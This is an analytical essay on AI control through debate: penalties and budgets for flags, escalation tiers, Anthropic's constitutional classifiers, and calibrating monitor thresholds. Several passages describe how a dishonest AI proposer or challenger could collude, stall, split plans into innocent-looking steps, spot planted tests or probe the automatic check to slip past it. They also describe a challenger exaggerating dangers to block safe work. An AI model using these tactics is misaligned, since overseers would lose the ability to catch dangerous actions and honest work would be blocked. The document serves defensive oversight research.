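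*Accord* (2026) proposes that jurors who put up a stake settle disputes that need human judgement. In its example, a client and a freelance developer disagree about whether work is finished, with 2,000 dollar-backed tokens at stake. Three jurors vote, and those on the winning side earn about seven tokens each plus a share of what the others forfeit. The system is safe only for disputes worth less than it would cost to bribe the jurors or buy a majority of the stakes, and a dispute over a possible catastrophe is likely to be worth far more.

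### Who should receive the forfeited stake

In a zero-sum debate, the proposer would collect the stake and so profit from false flags. If 10% of flags are audited and the stake is 20G, it would gain an average of 1.1G per false flag, even after losing G for each block that stands. This would give it a reason to make safe actions look dangerous.

Using the money to reward challengers is also risky. Arbitrum gives defenders only 1% of confiscated bonds, because an attacker could post the honest side's bonds as well and collect the reward. In a debate, a proposer could plant a dangerous action for a friendly challenger to find, and a reward of 9,990G would make this very tempting.

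Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, work out how much of a dishonest proposer's deposit should go to the challengers who expose the fraud. The system destroys the rest. Suppose the deposit is 1,000 and five challengers each spend up to 20 on exposing the fraud, with two of them secretly working with the proposer. The five share the reward equally, so it must be at least 100, or 10% of the deposit, to cover their spending. If the fraud has to cost the proposer and its two partners at least 70% of the deposit, the partners' two-fifths of the reward can't exceed 300, so the total reward can't exceed 750. The reward can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 75% of the deposit.

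If the system pays only one winner and the proposer sells places in the queue, a partner can always buy the first place. Every honest challenger then loses what it spent on checking. Lee and colleagues assume that fewer than half the challengers are colluding. This is doubtful when the challengers are copies of one AI model, because if one copy is willing to collude, the others probably are too.

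### Making silence costly

A penalty for false flags makes silence the safest choice. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that blockchain disputes also depend on at least one honest party paying enough attention to start one, and proposes random attention tests.

A judge could plant ten fake dangerous actions a day and fine the challenger for each one it misses. If the fakes look just like the 501 suspicious actions, about 2% of the suspicious-looking actions are tests. With a stake of 10G, the challenger would otherwise flag nothing, but a fine of about 5G for each missed test is enough to make it flag every suspicious-looking action. It still gains nothing by flagging actions it knows to be safe. However, a capable model may learn to recognise the tests and flag only those.

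### Reputation and flag budgets

The judge could let a challenger lose credibility instead of a stake. It could measure credibility by how often the challenger's flags turn out to be right, but this takes a long time to establish. If the judge audits 50 of the honest challenger's flags a day, it will confirm a danger about once every ten days. After a month, there is a 5% chance that it has confirmed none. A challenger that flags 5% of actions at random would look much the same for most of that time. Developers may also replace a model before it has built up a useful record. A challenger with a good reputation can also wait to raise a false flag until it would matter most.

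A budget is simpler. If the challenger can raise only 501 flags a day, it can cause at most 501 wrongful blocks. Even if it uses them all on random actions, the daily loss is about 1,450 units, compared with 9,999 under an unlimited veto. A challenger that gives even slight weight to preventing catastrophes will flag the most suspicious actions, because a wasted flag can't be used on a real danger.

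The limit can fail on a day when an attack produces 2,000 suspicious actions. A dishonest proposer could also use up the budget by proposing harmless actions that look dangerous. A reserve of extra flags that require a stake would help with both problems. Budgets also need a fixed list of challengers. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* warns that when anyone can join a dispute system, an attacker can create as many identities as it can afford. Developers who run their own debates can avoid this by deciding who takes part.

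### Stated probabilities and graded payoffs

A flag shows only that the challenger wants a block. The judge could instead ask for a probability and score it after an audit. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a challenger that reports a probability p of danger scores log₂ p if the action was dangerous and log₂(1 − p) if it was safe. Its expected score is highest when p matches its actual belief. A disinterested challenger could then report a 0.2% chance of danger without deciding whether that justifies a flag.

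This doesn't work as well if the challenger wants the block. Suppose it believes the chance of danger is 0.05%, half the threshold, but says 0.2% to get the action blocked. Even if the judge later audits every action, the exaggeration lowers its expected score by only about 0.0012 points. A point would have to be worth about 860G to deter the challenger.

A different approach is to score debaters on how far they convince the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did this in the debates about long stories that Bowman described. Each debater scored log₂ of the judge's final probability for their answer, so a narrow loss scored much higher than a heavy one. The judges scored log₂ of their probability for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round they asked for.

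Like the graded scores that Irving and colleagues suggest, this payoff discourages a losing debater from gambling on a wild warning. But it also discourages a true warning that the judge probably won't believe. A challenger whom the judge gives a 30% chance of being right scores −1.7. If a warning has a 15% chance of raising the judge's estimate to 90% but otherwise lowers it to 5%, the expected score is −3.7, so the challenger does better on average by not giving the warning, whether or not it is true.

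### Punishing only bad faith

Even when a challenger has good reason to flag a danger, the flag usually turns out to be false, so the judge might prefer to punish only flags raised without good reason. In a similar case, Michael and colleagues dropped Irving and colleagues' rule that a debater caught lying should automatically lose, partly because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and partly because the judge couldn't always tell whether someone had lied.

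In lawsuits, bad faith includes carelessness. *Modeling Frivolous Suits* observes that most research had focused on plaintiffs who know their case is baseless, although many baseless cases come from people who never investigated. In American federal courts, Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry before filing. In AI debate, a judge could similarly require the challenger to record what it checked before raising a flag. Without such a duty, penalizing only deliberate lies rewards a challenger for not finding out whether its flag is true. Training could also produce a model that sincerely believes in far too many dangers.

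The judge could also consider how badly a flag failed. Bebchuk and Chang (1996), in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, find that when plaintiffs can't predict the outcome, the right people won't always sue, whether each side pays its own legal costs or the loser pays both. They study rules under which who pays also depends on how clearly one side won. Similarly, the judge could take a challenger's stake only if the evidence available at the time put the chance of danger far below 0.1%. A challenger that reported a real 0.2% chance would lose nothing if the action proved safe. The auditor would have to estimate very small probabilities, but only well enough to recognise flags with almost no supporting evidence.

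Developers may also be able to remove the reward for winning. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI advisers settle their own disagreements or identify exactly where they differ, so that the judge has to check only that point. It proves, under assumptions about how much more capable the advisers are than the judge, that this works better than competitive debate when the judge is weak. A challenger that wants the block for its own sake would still have a reason to exaggerate. But if its only reason was to win the debate, G falls to zero, and the developers should then remove the stake too, because a challenger with nothing to gain from a block and something to lose from a mistake will raise a flag only if it is certain.

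## Escalation tiers: more evidence for stronger action

Penalties deter false flags. The judge can also make false flags less useful by allowing only a short delay for a flag without evidence and requiring more evidence for a longer one. This calls for escalation tiers, in which each check requires more resources and is more reliable than the one before it.

### An example ladder

This ladder is for the invented deployment with 10,000 actions a day:

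| Tier | Input | Evidence required | Time limit | Default in the meantime | Who may appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | The action and the flag | The flag names a type of harm and the step where it would begin | 1 minute | Hold the action | The challenger, with evidence the check didn't cover |
| Short debate on one named harm | The disputed step and a short case from each side | The automatic check finds the action suspicious | 1 hour | Hold the action, or run a version the judge can undo | Either side, once, with new evidence |
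| Expert audit | The whole action, the debate and a safe place to run tests | The judge finds the challenger's case convincing | 1 day | Hold the action and use the safe fallback | Either side, once, to another auditor |
| Standing block | The audit report | The auditor puts the danger above about 3% | 30 days, unless an auditor renews it | Block the action and use the safe fallback | The proposer, at any time, with new evidence or a safer version |

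A flag without evidence delays an action for a minute. If the automatic check finds nothing, the action goes ahead and the challenger has gained almost nothing. To stop the action for a month, the challenger has to win a debate and then have an auditor confirm the danger. These tiers delay actions by default, so the judge needs a different default when waiting is dangerous, as with the unpatched security hole.

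Longer holds need stronger evidence because they lose more. Suppose a safe action loses 1 unit for every day it waits, so that each wrongful block counted so far lasted a day. Let h be the loss from a check and the hold that goes with it, and d the chance that the check recognises a real danger. Allowing the action unchecked has an expected loss of pM, and checking it has an expected loss of h + p(1 − d)M. The check is worthwhile when

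p > h / (dM).

The table below compares the four responses, assuming that a debate uses 0.1 units of computing and judging time and that an audit uses a third of a unit of a specialist's time, as before. The last column uses the error rates from the next part of this section.

| Response | Loss if the action is safe | Worthwhile if danger is above | Danger when the judge has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
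| Automatic check, one-minute hold | 0.0007 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Debate, one-hour hold | 0.14 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 506 |
| Audit, one-day hold | 1.33 | 1 in 750 | 1 in 12 |
| 30-day block | 30 | 1 in 34 | Depends on the audit |

The automatic check uses so few resources that it would be worth running on every action, flagged or not. A debate is worthwhile only once the automatic check has found something suspicious, which raises the probability of danger above the base rate. If the challenger wins the debate, that probability is high enough to justify a 30-day block without an audit. But such blocks would lose an average of about 27 units each on safe actions, while an audit loses only 1.33.

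### Two checks in a row

Suppose the challenger flags everything, as it will if it gains from every block. The automatic check then has to examine all 10,000 actions. It catches 99% of the dangerous ones and also sends 5% of the safe ones to a debate. The debate catches 95% of the dangerous actions that reach it and wrongly finds against 2% of the safe ones. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, then together they have

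detection rate = 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, or about 94%

false-alarm rate = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Adding the debate cuts false alarms from 500 a day to 10, and the 490 safe actions that are no longer blocked are worth 490 units. It also lowers the detection rate by 5 percentage points, which adds about 50 units to the average daily loss because each miss loses 1,000 units. The daily loss would be 510 units if the judge blocked everything that failed the automatic check, and about 70 if it blocked only what failed both the check and the debate.

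These totals leave out the holds and the work of checking. On the full ladder, the total loss is about 152 units a day if the audits are always right: 7 from the one-minute holds, 71 from the debates, 15 from the audits and 60 from the missed catastrophes. Specialists audit about 11 actions a day, which takes less than four hours, instead of the 3,333 hours a day they would need to review this challenger's flags without the ladder.

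The result depends heavily on the automatic check. If the check missed 17% of dangerous actions, as the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode does, the ladder would catch only 79% of catastrophes and lose about 300 units a day. Later tiers can't make up for this, because actions that pass the automatic check never reach them.

Winning the debate also only roughly cancels out a failed automatic check. Failing the check multiplies the odds of danger by 0.99/0.05, or 19.8, and winning the debate multiplies them by 0.05/0.98, or about 0.051. An action that fails the check and then wins the debate is therefore about as likely to be dangerous as one that nobody has examined. The judge can release it when M is 1,000, because at these stakes it would also allow an unexamined action. At the same base rate but with M above about 9,900, the judge should block every action that fails the automatic check,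 even if it wins the debate. For harms that serious, the judge could hold a debate about every action and block any that fails the automatic check or loses the debate. This would catch 99.95% of dangers but block about 690 safe actions a day.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

Two checks can easily make the same mistake. For example, a safe update that requests an unusual permission may look suspicious to both the automatic check and the judge of a debate. If the debate repeats half of the automatic check's false alarms instead of 2%, 250 safe actions a day fail both. If it repeats more than about 90%, blocking only what fails both checks is worse than using the automatic check alone, because the debate still releases one real danger in 20.

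AI judges seem to share mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared an automated judge called JEV with three cheap language models, which repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Using JEV first and the other models only for doubtful cases saved money, but because of these shared errors it was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) offers a guarantee about agreement with human judges for a similar arrangement, in which a system estimates how confident each AI judge should be and passes a case on when confidence is too low. The guarantee would be useful for a danger that people can recognise, but if people can't see the danger, an AI judge could agree with them perfectly and still miss it.

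The safest way to keep the tiers' errors independent is to give each tier different evidence. In the example ladder, the automatic check reads the action, the debaters argue about one step of it, and the auditor can run tests.

### When to stop gathering evidence

Within a tier, the judge also has to decide when it has heard enough. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule for this kind of problem, the sequential probability ratio test, to help factories decide whether to accept a batch of goods without inspecting more items than necessary. The judge keeps a running likelihood ratio, starting at 1. Each new piece of evidence x multiplies it by

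P(x | dangerous) / P(x | safe).

The judge stops when the ratio crosses one of two boundaries. If α is the false-alarm rate it will accept and β the miss rate, the boundaries are approximately

block at (1 − β)/α, and release at β/(1 − α).

With α at 0.1% and β at 5%, the judge blocks the action when the ratio reaches 950 and releases it when the ratio falls to about 0.05. Between these thresholds, the judge asks for more evidence.

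For example, suppose the judge asks one question at a time and gets an alarming answer for 75% of dangerous actions and 25% of safe ones. Each alarming answer multiplies the ratio by 3, and each reassuring answer divides it by 3. The judge blocks the action once it has seven more alarming answers than reassuring ones, since 3⁷ is 2,187 and 3⁶ is 729. It releases the action once it has three more reassuring answers than alarming ones. A safe action takes about 6 questions on average and a dangerous one about 13. A test with a fixed number of questions would need 20 to keep both error rates within the same limits. Since nearly all actions are safe, the sequential test uses about 70% fewer questions.

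Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. But the proof assumes that the observations are independent random draws and that the judge knows how likely each one is under each hypothesis. A factory inspector who picks items at random comes close to meeting these assumptions, but a judge in a debate doesn't, because the debaters choose what to show.

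Suppose the judge could ask 40 questions about an action, and the challenger decides which come first. About 90% of safe actions have at least seven alarming answers. The challenger puts those seven questions first, the judge's likelihood ratio reaches 2,187, and the judge blocks the action. But nearly every dangerous action has seven alarming answers too, so the true likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. If the proposer chose the questions, it would need only three reassuring answers, and almost every dangerous action has three.

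Statisticians have extended sequential testing to observations that an adversary influences. In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025) give each hypothesis a set of possible distributions. An adversary who has seen all the earlier observations chooses which distribution in the set produces the next one. They find that being able to vary the number of observations still helps the detector, but the detector has to know the sets. If a debater can produce the same evidence whether the action is safe or dangerous, the two sets overlap, and the evidence is worthless when the debater chooses from the overlap. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022) instead limits how far the adversary can distort the data, but nobody knows of such a limit for a capable AI debater.

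The judge could choose the questions, either at random or from a list written in advance for each type of harm, so that the debaters could influence only the answers. However, random questions would probably miss a single fatal line. A reasonable compromise is to let the challenger pick the step to examine but not treat that choice as a random sample. The judge would count the whole debate as one piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio measured on debates about actions already known to be safe or dangerous.

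### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic uses tiers to protect its Claude models from misuse. Its constitutional classifiers are AI systems that look for attempts to get help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. They judge conversations without holding debates, but they involve the same tradeoff between false alarms and misses.

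The original system had no tiers, so a flag led straight to a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prototype was hard to get past but refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable. An improved version that covered only chemical weapons refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to less than 5%.

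The successor has two stages. A cheap classifier checks everything, and a more expensive one checks only what the cheap one flags. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four systems, including their own version of the older design:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
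|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version of that classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final two-stage system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Adding a second stage saved a great deal of computing but hardly changed the refusal rate, which went from 0.038% to 0.036%. This is partly because the researchers had tuned the earlier classifiers to refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. The two-stage version used 5.4 times less computing than the single classifier, but some of that saving came from newer models and better engineering, which would have cut even a single classifier's computing by a factor of three. The last column is based on few cases, because the testers found only one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000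 attempts.

In the final system, the first check is a "probe", a simple calculation on numbers that Claude already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Fewer than one in 100 of the probe's flags therefore led to a refusal. These rates are close to those in the invented ladder, which sends on 5% of safe actions for further checking and wrongly rules against 0.1%.

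Anthropic announced that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the original. In the paper, 0.05% is the share of all queries refused, which would include any attempts at misuse. The 87% reduction is relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The reduction is about a third relative to the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design.

The final system also supports using different evidence at different tiers. The probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The more compute-intensive stage also keeps the probe's result, giving it 55% of the weight in the final score and the classifier 45%. A judge using escalation tiers could likewise carry the result of each check forward,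 instead of letting the debate replace the automatic check's result.

### A milder response to weak evidence

A flag can also lead to a milder response than refusal. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This let Anthropic flag far more requests. In its early data, the switch happened in at most just under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the classifiers to catch requests that were probably harmless, and did so more broadly than for any earlier model.

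A low average rate of false alarms can hide a high rate in one field. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by the company Vals AI, in which Fable 5 scored 75.14% overall when the weaker model answered flagged questions. Counting those questions as failures lowered the overall score only to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. Flagging that many questions was a severe restriction for a scientist, and an answer from the weaker model was a much better default than no answer.

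A mild response can also last a long time if it has no expiry date. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and narrowed the restriction two months later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. It explains that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That is a good reason to start with a broad restriction, but many harmless requests got a weaker answer in the meantime. With an expiry date, Anthropic would have had to justify keeping the restriction.

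Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, describes a programme that relaxes the biology safeguards in advance for vetted people and organisations. For someone who would otherwise trigger the same false alarm every day, this is better than an appeal. In a debate, the judge could similarly exempt a routine type of action after several audits found it safe, as long as the exemption ended whenever the action changed.

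### Attacks on the ladder

A challenger whose goal is to stop safe work will try to escalate every action. If it could appeal just by asking, it would send all 10,000 actions to audit, and the ladder would save the specialists no time. The example ladder requires new evidence for an appeal, but a capable debater can nearly always find something new to say. A limit on appeals, like the budget for flags, is more reliable. Twenty appeals a day would take less than seven hours of specialist time. The judge could also require a larger stake at each tier.

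Both sides can exploit time limits. If an action moves up a tier whenever a check runs out of time, a challenger can stall to hold a safe action for a minute, then an hour, then a day, which loses about 1.04 units. Doing this to every safe action would lose about 10,400 units a day, more than under a veto rule. If the action went ahead when time ran out, a proposer with a dangerous plan would stall instead. Each side should therefore have its own clock, as in chess. A debater whose time runs out can't add anything more, and the judge decides on the evidence already presented. A proposer may also submit a plan an hour before it has to start, leaving no time for an audit. The judge can discourage this by requiring every urgent plan to include a safe fallback.

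A challenger can also split one objection into many. For example, it can replace a single warning that an update will erase the company's records with separate warnings about each of 20 databases, and ask for 20 debates. If each debate has an independent 2% chance of wrongly finding danger, a safe update has a 33% chance of failing at least one. About 166 of the 500 safe actions that reach the debates each day would then go to audit, compared with 10 when each action has one debate. Holding the debates one after another would also delay each action by 20 hours.

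The judge can prevent this by allowing one hold and one debate per action, about the harm the challenger considers most serious. The judge should weigh several signs of the same harm together in one debate. If the judge does allow 20 debates, it has to cut the false-alarm rate of each to about 0.1% to keep the overall rate at 2%, and it will then miss more real dangers. The proposer can also split a dangerous plan into steps that each look harmless, so the automatic check should examine each step together with the earlier ones.

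A dishonest proposer has most reason to target the automatic check, because an action that passes it gets no further scrutiny. If a proposer learned enough about the check to raise its miss rate from 1% to 30%, the tiers together would catch only about two-thirds of catastrophes. One defence is to make repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic normally doesn't charge for a request that it blocks before Claude has begun to answer, but it does charge in some categories, including biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, so few honest users pay for a false alarm.

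## Setting an alarm threshold from data

The automatic check in the example ladder sends 5% of safe actions to a debate and catches 99% of dangerous ones, but these rates are assumed. A real detector scores each action by how suspicious it looks, and its developers choose the alarm threshold, the score above which it flags an action. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. Developers can measure false alarms fairly accurately because safe actions are common, but misses are much harder to measure because real catastrophes are rare.

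### Calibration step by step

Developers can calibrate the threshold in five steps:

1. Choose the unit that the detector judges, such as a message, an action or a whole task.
2. Collect safe examples of that unit that played no part in building the detector.
3. Fix a false-alarm budget, which is the largest share of safe units that the detector may flag.
4. Score the safe examples and set the threshold so that few enough of them score above it.
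5. Measure how many dangerous examples the detector catches at that threshold.

False alarms add up over a long task, as they do when a challenger splits one objection into many debates. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of raising a flag, give a safe task a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The false-alarm budget should therefore apply to whatever the judge stops. If one flag stops a whole task, developers should set the threshold using the highest score from each safe task.

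Collecting safe cases is hard because somebody has to confirm that they are safe. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConformalGuard*, a study of malicious-email detectors, that confirmed-safe emails are not a random sample. If developers use only actions that passed an earlier check, they leave out the safe actions that look suspicious. The threshold is then too low, and the detector raises more false alarms than its budget allows.

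A dangerous action among the supposedly safe ones raises the threshold instead, because its score is high. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) proposes a correction for mislabelled cases, which otherwise make the threshold stricter than the budget requires. In the invented deployment, 3,000 actions picked at random have a 26% chance of including a catastrophic one.

If developers have 2,000 safe cases and want false alarms on at most 1% of safe cases, they could set the threshold so that 20 of the 2,000 exceed it. But the true false alarm rate would then be above 1% about half the time, because a random sample is about as likely to make the threshold slightly too low as slightly too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this approach on 1,000 simulated data sets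 with a limit of 5%, and about half of the thresholds exceeded the limit.

Their remedy is to leave a margin. If m of the n safe cases score above the threshold, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the budget α is at most

Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to m,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. Developers pick the largest m that keeps this chance below a limit such as 5%. With 2,000 safe cases and a 1% budget, m is 12.

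Bista and colleagues use a method called conformal calibration, which gives a weaker guarantee. For a new case x, they calculate

p(x) = (1 + number of safe cases that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

and flag x if p(x) is no greater than α. With 2,000 safe cases and a 1% budget, the detector flags an action if no more than 19 of them score as high. The false-alarm rate stays within the budget on average over all the samples the developers might have collected, but it can exceed the budget for the sample they actually have. A company that will use one threshold for months has good reason to prefer the stricter method.

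### How many cases are enough

If a detector has an error rate of p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if developers see no errors in n cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error, and showing 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The same calculation gives the smallest number of safe cases needed to guarantee a given false-alarm budget. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that if a threshold at the highest safe score can't guarantee the budget, no lower threshold can. At 95% confidence, the minimum is 29 safe cases for a 10% budget, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

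Conformal calibration needs fewer safe cases. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which applies the method to a different problem, notes that N comparison cases can't guarantee an error rate below 1/(N + 1). For a false-alarm budget of 0.1%, 999 safe cases are therefore enough. But if the developers set the threshold at the highest of those 999 scores, there is a 37% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 0.1%.

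In the invented deployment, 3,000 safe actions arrive in about seven hours. If a specialist needs 20 minutes to confirm each one, the work takes 1,000 hours, which is as large a loss as one catastrophe. The cases also have to be independent. If the 3,000 are ten similar actions from each of 300 tasks, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent cases, which would only support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%.

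### A budget or an expected cost

The Neyman-Pearson method sets a limit on false alarms and then catches as many dangers as possible within that limit. The alternative is to choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss, which applies the cost-ratio rule for blocking to the detector's scores. For this, developers need to know the base rate and the loss from each kind of error. For the Neyman-Pearson method, they need only safe cases and a decision about how many false alarms are tolerable.

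The developers can't tell from a budget whether the flags are worth having. Suppose a detector's scores for safe and dangerous actions follow bell curves of equal width, with dangerous actions scoring three standard deviations higher on average, and the judge blocks every flagged action. As before, a wrongful block loses 1 unit and a miss loses 1,000.

| False-alarm budget | Dangers missed | Daily loss, one catastrophe a day | Daily loss, one catastrophe every ten days |
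|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 588 | 509 |
| 1% | 25% | 350 | 125 |
| 0.1% | 54% | 546 | 64 |
| No flags at all | 100% | 1,000 | 100 |

A 1% false-alarm budget is almost exactly the best choice when there is one catastrophe a day, but it is worse than having no detector when there is one every ten days.

Minimising expected cost is the better method when developers know the base rate and agree on the costs, as a bank may for card fraud. For catastrophes, the base rate is usually a guess, so a false-alarm budget is easier to defend because developers can measure the false alarm rate. The budget also limits the work the detector creates for reviewers. Developers can still use their best guess about the base rate to choose between a budget of 1% and one of 0.1%.

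Some safety engineers do the reverse and hold the miss rate fixed. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this for camera-based alarms. The method suits fires because there are many pictures of them to calibrate on, but a judge has no such collection for an unprecedented disaster.

### Why a good average can hide a useless threshold

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. It averages over every possible threshold, including those that would flag far too many safe actions. The invented detector above has an AUROC of 0.98, yet it misses more than half of dangers at a budget of 0.1%.

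Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of dangerous actions at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose one detector scores 10% of safe actions above every dangerous action and the other 90% below. Its AUROC is 0.90, but at any threshold that flags fewer than 10% of safe actions, it catches no dangerous ones. Another detector scores 80% of dangerous actions above every safe one, and its scores for the remaining 20% are indistinguishable from those for safe actions. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but it can catch 80% of dangerous actions with no false alarms.

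Gao tested probes, which detect attacks by reading a language model's internal activity, on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, instructions hidden in emails and other data are meant to hijack an AI agent. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts at a task. But when Gao set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget over sets of ten attempts, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the hidden instructions. By the 3/n rule, its true detection rate at that threshold is probably below about 8%.

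The threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% failed differently. Gao's main probe flagged 18.7% of the safe test cases, and a version combined with a text-based detector flagged 20%. The safe calibration cases apparently differed from the safe test cases, since chance alone would produce a rate of 18.7% or more only about once in 570 tries. There were also only 38 dangerous cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance.

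Probes did better on two other tasks. The combined detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93 and caught 64% and 72% of the target cases at a 5% budget. A fourth task had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, too few for even a 10% budget, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. Setting none is better than reporting a false-alarm rate of zero for a detector that never flags anything.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups of tasks. In the AgentDojo test, the text-based detector flagged 2.7% of safe cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. The 14.3% is very uncertain because it comes from only two false alarms. All the correct detections were in Slack cases too, so the detector gave users of the other services no protection. A separate false-alarm budget for each group would prevent this imbalance, but a 5% budget would then require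 59 safe cases from each group.

### Scores that are too coarse

A threshold can separate two actions only if they have different scores. Bista and colleagues asked two older language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, how likely each email was to be malicious. Claude gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10. With a threshold tuned in the usual way to flag at most 1% of safe emails, Claude flagged 4%. Two standard methods of correcting its probabilities made no difference, because they changed the values of the 11 scores but didn't separate emails with the same score.

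Conformal calibration reduced Claude's false-alarm rate to 0.8%, but the share of malicious emails it caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the false-alarm rate fell from 1.5% to 0.1% and the detection rate from 88.7% to 56.4%. Lowering the threshold to the next score would have caused too many false alarms, so the false-alarm rate stayed well below the permitted limit. In a separate test, Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary and averaged three for each email. This raised the number of different scores from 33 to 105 and the detection rate from 28.5% to 73.2%, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% in both cases.

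Ties at the top of the scale are worse, because they can make a false-alarm budget impossible to meet. If a detector gives its highest score to 30% of safe cases, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 30% of them. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found this problem when they tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, with a false-alarm budget of 10%. One monitor read the whole conversation and judged whether its overall purpose was harmful. In transcripts with hidden malicious instructions, its false-alarm rate couldn't be brought below 63%, and another monitor's couldn't be brought below 86%.

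When the monitor read the same conversation but was asked to judge only what the agent was doing, it caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts within the budget. Both the safe and harmful transcripts contained malicious instructions, but they differed in whether the agent followed them. In a debate, a detector that reacts to alarming words would similarly give high scores to every action that the challenger describes as catastrophic. A detector that judges the action itself has a better chance of distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones.

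### Measuring misses without real catastrophes

The 3/n rule also applies to misses. To show that the automatic check misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions, as the example ladder assumes, developers would need about 300 dangerous actions with no misses. The invented deployment would take 300 days to produce that many, and some could cause catastrophes in that time. If a harm occurs once in 100 million actions, this deployment would produce one case every 27 years.

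Even a real collection of failures may be too small to estimate the miss rate precisely. The 17% miss rate of Anthropic's auto mode classifier comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the invented deployment, that range means losing between 90 and 300 units a day to misses.

Developers therefore have to test on substitutes, such as attacks they write themselves. These tests show whether the detector recognises the dangers its developers thought of. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a single AI model wrote all the agents' actions and simulated every tool's output. They say that good results on the benchmark suggest a monitor will catch unintentional abuses, but are no evidence of how well it would withstand a deliberate adversary. A debater could be such an adversary, so a detection rate from a benchmark is best treated as optimistic.

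The timing of a flag also matters. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it carried out the harmful goal. Within the 10% budget, most monitors flagged 78–96% of the transcripts in which attackers had split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, but even the best raised its first flag inside the window in only about half of them. Nearly all its other first flags came before the window. An early flag may still prevent the harm, but the judge has to decide before the transcript shows anything harmful.

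### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Safe actions change over time, so a threshold set last year may flag far too many of them today. Bista and colleagues show that if the share of safe cases that has changed is at most ε, the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε, where α is the rate the threshold was set to allow. When α is small, even a small change can push the rate far above it. If α is 0.1%, a 1% change could raise the false-alarm rate to 1.1%, eleven times the allowed rate.

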